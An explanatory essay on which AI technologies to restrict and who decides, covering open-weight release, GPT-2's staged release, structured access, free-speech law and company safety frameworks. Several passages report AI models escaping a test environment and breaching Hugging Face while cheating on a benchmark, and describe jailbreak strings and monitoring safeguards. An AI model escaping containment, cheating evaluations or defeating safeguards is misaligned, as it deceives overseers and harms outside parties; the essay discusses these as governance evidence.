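# Deciding Which AI Technologies to Restrict, and Holding the Deciders to Account

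## Openness, misuse and the decision to restrict

Much of artificial intelligence is dual-use technology, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A voice-cloning program can dub a film into another language or imitate someone's grandson on the phone to ask for money. So each time researchers produce a new model or method of this kind, somebody has to decide whether to publish it, withhold it, or give it only to some people. Restriction may keep a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it, but it also leaves power with whoever already holds the technology, slows the scientists who would have built on it, and can shut out people who need it to defend themselves. People disagree about how to weigh these effects, and at least as much about who should weigh them and what happens when that party gets it wrong.

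Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) explain in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* that machine learning researchers can rarely avoid misuse by working only on harmless things, because the goal of a whole field may itself be usable as a weapon. For example, the same software that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them at scale. Much of the argument therefore happens at the point of release.

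### Why nobody can recall published weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put that file online for anyone to download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licence conditions and without the code used to train them.

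A developer has several options between keeping a model fully secret and releasing its weights. It can offer the model through a chat application or through a programming interface that lets other software send requests to the model. It can also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) on the developer's machines. In all of these arrangements, known as structured access, people use the model through a service that the developer controls, and the developer keeps the weights.

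The difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights matters most when something goes wrong. A developer who hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit how much they use it, cut off an abuser, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and observes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. The new holder can strip out the safety training, connect the model to other tools and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI also released an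 open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was drawing over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but the existing copies would have kept working.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. This is a reason to wait, but waiting also forgoes benefits that can't be recovered. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's internals and check its developer's claims. Hospitals and firms can run the model on their own premises without sending sensitive data elsewhere, speakers of neglected languages can adapt it, and security teams can use it without depending on a handful of suppliers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus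 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers publish the weights, while others might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if their developers keep them closed.

The largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run and modify that, according to Tse and colleagues, the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced actors. Hosting a model, meanwhile, restricts access to it only as long as its weights stay secret. Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service in 2022.

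### Two principles from Montréal

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early attempt to write down rules for responsible AI, contains a conflict between openness and preventing misuse. The Université de Montréal published it after some 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and interested parties. Under the heading of prudence, the Declaration states that when misuse of an AI system endangers public health or safety and is highly probable, "it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination to its algorithm". Under democratic participation, however, it states, "Artificial intelligence research should remain open and accessible to all."

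Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, set these two sentences against each other. The drafters had anticipated such conflicts. They ranked no principle above another, and they wrote that one principle's field of application generally sets the limits of another. They set one such limit themselves, writing that public authorities should open the code of their decision-making algorithms to everyone, except where an algorithm presents a high risk of serious danger if misused.

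One can read the Declaration consistently as supporting openness, with an exception for technologies whose misuse would be dangerous and is likely. But the passage on restriction does not specify who judges whether these two conditions are met, how likely misuse must be, or what to do about a catastrophe that is improbable but very large. Two careful people could apply the same sentence to the same model and reach opposite answers, which is more or less what happened ten weeks later.

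### The GPT-2 case

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose, which was new at the time. OpenAI declined to release the full model's weights, the training code or the dataset, and instead published a much smaller version and a technical paper (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as misleading news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

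Many researchers were unimpressed. In a tweet quoted by IEEE Spectrum, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton described the technology as unremarkable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether withholding the model was right but criticized how OpenAI had done it. It objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers without anything like a rigorous risk assessment, and had let a few journalists try the full model but not independent researchers. EFF also rejected the comparison with "responsible disclosure", the computer security practice of telling a software maker about a flaw and publishing it once a fix exists. It argued that no vendor could patch believable fake news and that OpenAI had set no date for publication.

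Hugh Zhang, an editor at the magazine The Gradient, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose much of their power once everybody knows about them, which is why Photoshop did little lasting damage. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

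In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, releasing a technology in steps, over time or to successively wider groups. It published a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that month and a 774-million-parameter version in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, worked with colleagues to build their own version with the full 1.5 billion parameters. They put the weights online, as they describe in *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

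OpenAI reported at the time that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for text from the version already public. Other partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.

It's hard to say which side this vindicated. One would expect no visible misuse whether GPT-2 had never been dangerous or nine months of warning had helped, and there is no way to know what would have happened without the delay. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Jack Clark, then its policy director, gave a different justification, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was generating one. The delay did become a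 precedent, and Solaiman's chart of language model releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that closed and limited access grew more common after GPT-2.

### What to release, when, and to whom

In much of the debate over GPT-2, people treated release as a yes-or-no question. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this was needlessly polarizing, and they divided the decision into content, timing and distribution.

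The content that researchers release can be a finished program that anyone can run, the trained model, the source code, the training data, or only a paper describing the idea. The researchers behind Face2Face, a technique for altering a person's facial expressions in live video, described their method but did not release the code. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that three years later nobody had turned it into an easily usable product, and they judged harmful use vastly less likely as a result.

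Besides staged release, the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and civil society groups together, describes timed release, where the developer announces a publication date in advance, and evented release, where the developer waits for an outside trigger, such as a rival group coming close to the same result. Zhang's fallback proposal for GPT-2, a public commitment to a specific date, was a timed release. Any delay is meant to let defences catch up while that is still possible. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which a capability becomes much harder to deal with once it is easy to use and has proved profitable to criminals.

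Distribution concerns who gets the technology. The developer can give everyone access, consider requests one by one, or admit people and organizations that have passed a check, which is called vetted access. In 2019, the synthetic video company Synthesia worked only with closely vetted clients. Vetting works better for hosted models than for downloadable ones because, as Solaiman warns, an approved user can send the downloaded weights to someone else.

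A single release usually involves all three choices. In May 2019 OpenAI released a medium-sized GPT-2 to the public and gave the two larger versions to selected partners in the AI and security communities, while it studied whether to release them more widely.

### Who decides, and who can correct them

A menu of options doesn't choose for itself. Whittlestone and Ovadya therefore put five questions to the AI community:

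1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should researchers use each one?
3. What process should govern the choice?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who or what should manage all of this, and pay for it?

The public argument over GPT-2 was mostly about the second question. A company can answer the first three questions quite well without addressing the others. By 2019, for instance, Google had committed to reviewing research for potential abuse before sharing it, and had named the factors it considers, including how large the benefit is relative to the harm and what options exist for mitigation. But Google still did the reviewing itself. Older fields divide this work among more organizations. In biology, specialist organizations sort microorganisms into risk classes that laboratories then follow, and in computer security, separate bodies coordinate the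 disclosure of flaws.

Deciding and managing can also belong to different people. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, suggests that a neutral third party choose who gets early access during a staged release. An outside auditor who depends on the developer for access may worry that publishing something unflattering will end that access. A separate board would remove that worry, or at least the appearance of it.

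An organization that decides whether a technology is released, or who may use it, is a gatekeeper. The developer is the obvious example, but a government agency, scientific journal or review board can also be one. Gatekeepers have their own interests. The Partnership on AI describes a company that writes an overly restrictive release policy to protect its intellectual property while claiming to act responsibly. From outside, such a company may look identical to one that is sincerely worried, at least if neither has to show its evidence to anyone.

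This is why people demand accountability, a word often used loosely. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a professional body. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* splits the relationship into steps and calls the first, the obligation to give reasons, answerability. Accountability for a release decision means a duty to explain it to someone who can impose a consequence or have the decision changed, whereas answerability requires only the explanation.

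Giving reasons for a decision is different from being accountable for it. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it gave its reasons, promised to discuss the matter again in six months, and did so. That was quite a lot of explaining by the industry's standards, but it was voluntary, and no outside body had the power to order OpenAI to release the model or keep it back. Critics could damage OpenAI's reputation, which is a consequence of a sort and may have nudged it toward the staged release, but OpenAI could still choose whether to listen. The same distinction applies when a company refuses a researcher vetted access and politely explains why. She has received an answer, but if she can also appeal to someone with the power to overturn the refusal, the company is accountable to them.

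Publishing everything does not solve the problem, because openly releasing a model's weights removes the gatekeeper, the one party that could have answered for later uses. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many parties and several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a harm.

### Four positions

People tend to take one of four positions on how to decide which AI technologies to restrict. Some hold that developers and researchers should publish by default, and that anyone who wants a restriction must first show harm, usually beyond what existing tools already allow. Others would leave the decision to developers, who know their systems best and can act fastest. A third group wants governments to decide, because only a public authority can bind every company and claim to act for everyone affected. This proposal is no longer only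 theoretical, since the US government moved into reviewing frontier models in 2026. A fourth group distrusts any single gatekeeper, public or private, and would divide the authority among several bodies that can check and correct one another.

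## The case for openness unless harm is shown

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) is a typical statement of the first position. Brooks argues that powerful open models "should be permitted by default", and that governments should restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would deal with it. He gives little weight to speculative projections as evidence. Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, does accept restrictions on technology built for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use.

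The position has libertarian supporters, such as the Cato Institute in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, and broad commercial backing. By early August 2026, more than 270 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Many of them stand to gain from open models. The Straits Times, in *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, points out that such models widen the market for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic, which declined to sign, also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models.

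### Concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the best-known argument about power. He was answering a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. The argument of Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to do harm.
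2. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window.
3. People with the full model can modify it, study its internals and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead of everyone else.
4. Companies, states and criminals who want the same advantage will train their own model, for which Howard assumed a cost of about $100 million, or get one through theft, bribery or blackmail.

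Howard concludes that restricting AI would leave it with the rich and the unscrupulous, and take it from the people who might need protection from them. He thinks a licensing board would make things worse, since it would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He would instead regulate how AI is used, by holding people liable for the harm they do, securing sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and requiring anyone who connects AI to critical infrastructure to disclose it.

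This argument gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, which makes it awkward for anyone who wants to restrict AI because it is powerful. But the second premise seems too strong. A regulator need not demand a guarantee against all harm, and could hold back a few models for a limited time.

Events in June 2026 illustrated Howard's worry. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by shutting the models down altogether. The National reported that later that month OpenAI, at the White House's request, at first offered its newest models only to a small group of partners. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, warned of a future "where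 the few control an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology". A single letter could lead to the loss of all access to Anthropic's models because the company hosted them. If people had already downloaded the weights, the government could not have taken them back, which is an argument for or against open weights depending on how dangerous the models were.

Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim is now harder to defend. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. A rule that covered only deployed products would have missed this incident, though the incident doesn't support the case for closed development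 either.

Publishing weights also spreads some kinds of power much better than others. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of democratizing AI: widening who develops it, uses it, profits from it and governs it. They find that open release does most for development and least for governance. Training a frontier model takes money, chips and staff that most downloaders lack. The original developer can use outsiders' improvements in its own products and recruit the people who made them. A company that publishes its weights still makes that decision alone, on behalf of everyone, and although people can then stop relying on it as a supplier, publication gives them no say in what it builds next.

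### Outside scrutiny

A second argument is that developers miss flaws in their own systems. Outsiders bring different skills and have less reason to keep quiet about flaws. They can find some flaws only by taking the model apart and altering it. If this is true, publishing the weights should make models safer. Open-source software is the usual precedent. Howard notes that nearly every website runs on an open-source server, and that security specialists distrust "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy for protection.

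Seger and colleagues think the comparison with software fails for repairs. A programmer who learns of an ordinary bug can usually fix it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Developers often can't locate the cause of a fault in a model, and their fixes tend to be partial. Users of a downloaded model must also choose to install the new version. Safety updates often remove something the old version could do, so some users, and certainly malicious ones, will prefer the old version.

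Users can also remove the safeguards. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a safety filter that people easily disabled, and Stability AI later removed inappropriate images from the training data. Removing safeguards is cheap compared with building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but at most six cents to run on a 750-word prompt.

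Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The method also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were secret. Seger and colleagues consider this a danger, because access to open models exposed weaknesses in other models. A supporter of openness could reply that the experiment shows the value of scrutiny, since outside researchers found a flaw in three companies' products. Who benefits more from such a discovery depends on whether the companies can fix the flaw before attackers exploit it.

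A model may stay unsafe even when scrutiny finds its flaws. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier than American ones to prompt into breaking their safety rules. Several of the Chinese models also wrote less secure code depending on who was asking.

### Defenders, small firms and poorer countries

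The letter's signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. Any list of approved defenders will leave out most defenders. On this view, restriction may weaken defence more than attack, although this depends partly on how long restriction delays attackers. EFF made this complaint about the June restrictions, which kept security teams from using the best models to find and fix flaws.

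Small firms and public bodies want open models partly because they can adapt them to their own work. Brooks reports that by August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The Manhattan Institute adds that any company with servers can host public weights, so competition pushes the price of using a model toward the cost of the computing.

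For poorer countries, open weights also offer some independence. A hospital in Ghana that relies on a hosted American model could lose access overnight because of a decision in Washington, whereas a copy on its own machines would keep working. However, Seger and colleagues stress that people need training, fast networks and computing power to benefit much from open weights.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter in July 2026. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. But he disputed the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deliver. This objection is serious because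 it holds even if attack is much faster than defence in only one field.

Brooks would answer that the model is only one place to stop an attack. Companies that synthesize DNA can control dangerous orders, for example, and security firms can patch vulnerable software. Whether such measures would stop the worst attacks is an empirical question, and the evidence has been changing. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim is hard to reconcile, at least for hacking, with the breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability.

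### Code as speech

The legal argument begins with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. US courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", where a speaker needs official permission before publishing. If code can express ideas, and weights are a kind of code, then a law requiring a licence to publish weights is probably unconstitutional.

Daniel Bernstein did much to advance the idea that code can be speech. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, its human-readable text. The State Department classified Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed an export licence for both. Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour. The majority reasoned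 that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that code loses protection because it can also run a computer.

The court did not rule out all licensing. It applied three safeguards from an earlier Supreme Court case about film censorship:

1. The restraint must last only for a brief, specified period.
2. A court must be able to review it quickly.
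3. The censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof.

The encryption rules failed this test. Officials could refer an application to the President, who faced no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The third safeguard requires the party that wants the restriction to prove the need for it, which is nearly Brooks's whole position. Together the safeguards would also make licensing officials accountable, because a judge could overturn a refusal.

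The case is a weak precedent, however, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, adds that weights differ from source code because even an expert cannot read them and people use them mainly to make a machine do something. He allows for exceptions, such as a restriction that stopped people from using a model at all.

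Free-speech advocates have since made other arguments. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, focuses on what models produce. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails. These arguments protect the use and design of models more clearly than the publication of weights.

In February 2026 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. The case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), concerned files for 3D-printing guns. Their publisher, Defense Distributed (2026), asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. Under the Third Circuit's test, a researcher who publishes model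 weights for others to study would presumably have a stronger First Amendment claim than a company shipping a product.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that even a win for the free-speech side would leave room for regulation. EFF, which represented Bernstein and still holds that code is speech, accepts that real cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations". The First Amendment also restrains only the government, so it gives a researcher no claim against a company that keeps its weights private.

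### What other arrangements can replace

Seger and colleagues argue that developers can deliver much of the benefit of openness without publishing weights. They did not consider the models of 2023 too dangerous to release, but they expected some later ones to be. The table lists their main alternatives and what each keeps and loses.

| Benefit of open weights | Alternative | What it keeps | What it loses |
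|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Access for auditors, rewards for reporting faults | Most tests of how a model behaves | Independence, if the developer picks the testers |
| Safety research | Special interfaces or downloads for vetted researchers | Much work that involves fine-tuning, and study of internals where the developer allows it | Research by people whom the developer turns down |
| New applications | Plug-ins, downloads for vetted firms | Many commercial uses | Freedom to alter the model without asking |
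| Influence over AI | Citizens' assemblies, oversight boards chosen democratically, regulation | Possibly more public influence than open weights give | The option of going your own way |

Most of these alternatives can't give users the privacy and independence of a local copy. Brooks calls closed developers' privacy promises "parchment guarantees". Letting vetted users download a copy comes closer, but only for those who pass the check.

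It is also unclear how well outsiders can test a model they reach only through an interface. OpenAI ran a trial that rewarded people for reporting safety problems in ChatGPT. The more than 1,500 submissions seemed to reveal little that OpenAI's own testers had missed, perhaps because outsiders had little to add or because they couldn't see enough of the model.

Seger and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, which they call "independence by permissions". Researchers may do honest work on a closed model, but the developer's permissions determine which questions they can study. Like the Stanford report on foundation models, Seger and colleagues would have a third party decide who gets access, and they propose a body representing several interests. Without such a body, these alternatives widen access but leave the developer in control of it, which was Howard's original complaint.

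### US and Chinese policy

The US government took up a version of the openness position in July 2024, after President Biden had asked for advice on open-weight models. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), sets out three options: restrict open weights, monitor them while building the capacity to respond, or simply accept or promote them. NTIA chose monitoring. In the summary, NTIA (2024) stressed that open weights make AI tools available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals.

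NTIA's *Recommendations* said the agency had too little evidence of marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond existing tools, to justify restrictions. The agency also lacked the evidence to rule out restrictions permanently, and a ban would have made that evidence harder to gather. NTIA therefore wanted the government to track specific risks, set a threshold for each, and consider intervening once a model crossed one. It also wanted some models tested before their developers published the weights.

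The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open one. During that time, officials can study the closed model and decide what to do. Once an open model has the capability, a restriction achieves much less. The runway may now be short. Amodei says that Chinese companies, many of which publish their weights, can get within a few months of the American frontier by training on the outputs of American models.

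The Trump administration supports American open-weight models more actively. In August 2026 it told AI companies about a framework for voluntary government testing before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the exemption covers American open-weight models, though the government might still review one after a breakthrough in its capabilities.

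Washington is much warier of Chinese models. The Straits Times reported in November that the administration was considering requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and that two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using open-weight Chinese models. Such rules can limit who uses a model in the United States, but they can't recall one that has already been published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

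According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source of open-weight models, partly because of state subsidies. But these companies must also follow Beijing's laws and content rules, so few of the Western advocates quoted here would call China's approach open.

### What evidence would justify a restriction

Supporters of openness say when they might accept restrictions. NTIA would consider them if the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Brooks wants convincing evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

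A persuasive case for restricting a model would probably start with a test before release. Suppose people using the model with its safeguards removed could complete the difficult steps of making a dangerous pathogen, and similar people using existing tools could not. A supporter of openness would then ask whether controls on DNA synthesis would stop them anyway, and whether an equally capable model was already available to download. If the answer to both questions was no, Brooks's own standard would seem to require a restriction. Howard might still object that restricting the model would give a few people too much power.

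The two sides are closer on testing than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Brooks would accept, if necessary, a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. The two sides are more likely to disagree about what to do when test results are ambiguous. Brooks would let the developer release the model, while Seger and colleagues give more weight to the fact that a release can't be reversed.

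An actual attack would prove harm too late for anyone to withhold the weights, so the evidence has to come from tests. The current US exemption goes further than Brooks asks, because it excludes American open-weight models from even the voluntary government tests. The government might review one of these models after a breakthrough, but someone else would have to notice the breakthrough first.

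## The case for leaving the decision to developers

The second position holds that developers should decide what to restrict because they are the people most likely to notice a dangerous new capability. They can test a model with its safeguards switched off before anyone outside the company has heard of it. The Trump administration has leaned toward this position, encouraging AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

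### Knowledge, speed and cost

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is probably the best evidence for this view. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August.

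An agency could hardly have moved as quickly, because Astra was not public and most of the evidence was on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI could also build controls that an outsider could only have requested. Its new detectors inspect a model's internal activity as the model produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

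Developers also have something to lose if their systems cause harm. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety concerns when he delayed the company's stock market listing until 2027. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control of their systems. However, the threat of such losses deters only harms that come to light and that people can trace to the company. The losses may also be too small to deter a catastrophe, since a company can't lose more than it owns.

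The events of that summer count against the developers too. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. A developer that learns of a danger first can also delay telling everyone else. WYSO also reports that outside researchers found further incidents, which they say the company had known about and not disclosed.

### Structured access

A developer that restricts a model can still offer it through structured access. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the practice and set out the rationale for it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observes that software is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without owning it. To keep such use safe, a developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering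 it. Shevlane argues that both tasks are much easier when the system runs in the cloud than when it runs on the user's own hardware. A hosted model could then help a biologist plan a routine experiment but refuse to explain how to make a virus spread more easily.

A plan from October 2024, still on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), shows how such a service might work. The first layer adjusts the safeguards to the group of users. Separate AI models called classifiers then check each request, and check the answer as the main model writes it. A slower system examines the finished answers more thoroughly. Finally, staff look for jailbreaks (tricks that defeat the safeguards) and patch them quickly.

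With such a service, a developer can keep revising its decision about release, so an early mistake does less harm. But the developer could also use the controls meant for cutting off criminals to cut off critics or competitors. Shevlane saw much room to develop both the technology of structured access and the institutions around it.

### What the safety frameworks require

The leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out how they will make these decisions. Each framework relies on capability thresholds, rules that require safeguards when a model has certain dangerous capabilities. The table compares the latest versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

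| | OpenAI (version 2) | Anthropic (version 3.4) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Critical levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
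| What a level triggers | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Protections that Anthropic plans for that threshold, and an analysis in a public Risk Report | A review of the remaining risk before deployment; at Critical levels, also a written safety case |
| Who signs off | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
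| Who can overrule them | The board of directors | The board; in some cases an outside trust must also approve | Not specified |

The levels differ in how much they leave to judgement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented routes. Anthropic's first weapons threshold covers a model that significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon. Its second covers a model that gives a well-funded team expertise equal to that of a leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Google DeepMind adds "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a Critical level.

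Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most precise, and it shows how hard it is to be precise. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July.

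In November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. Still, the same company had written the threshold, rewritten it and decided when it applied.

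### Who can overrule the company's leaders

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend anything from approving a model to strengthening its safeguards, but the leadership makes the final decision. The directors can reverse it, as at most companies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's current version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The company therefore had to work out many of the details in August 2026, when it had a model that might be Critical, and it promised to revise the framework afterwards.

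Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangements. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about the models it covers. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. The report needs approval from both bodies only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

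At least 200 employees see the full text of a Risk Report, and the trust can also demand an outside review of it. Otherwise, the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's November announcement was based on future models, so this requirement may not apply yet, although the company's broader plans for the threshold include outside review.

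Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework devotes one paragraph to governance. It refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews and to "escalation procedures", but doesn't identify the person or committee that accepts a risk, so an outsider would not know whom to ask to explain a bad decision. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

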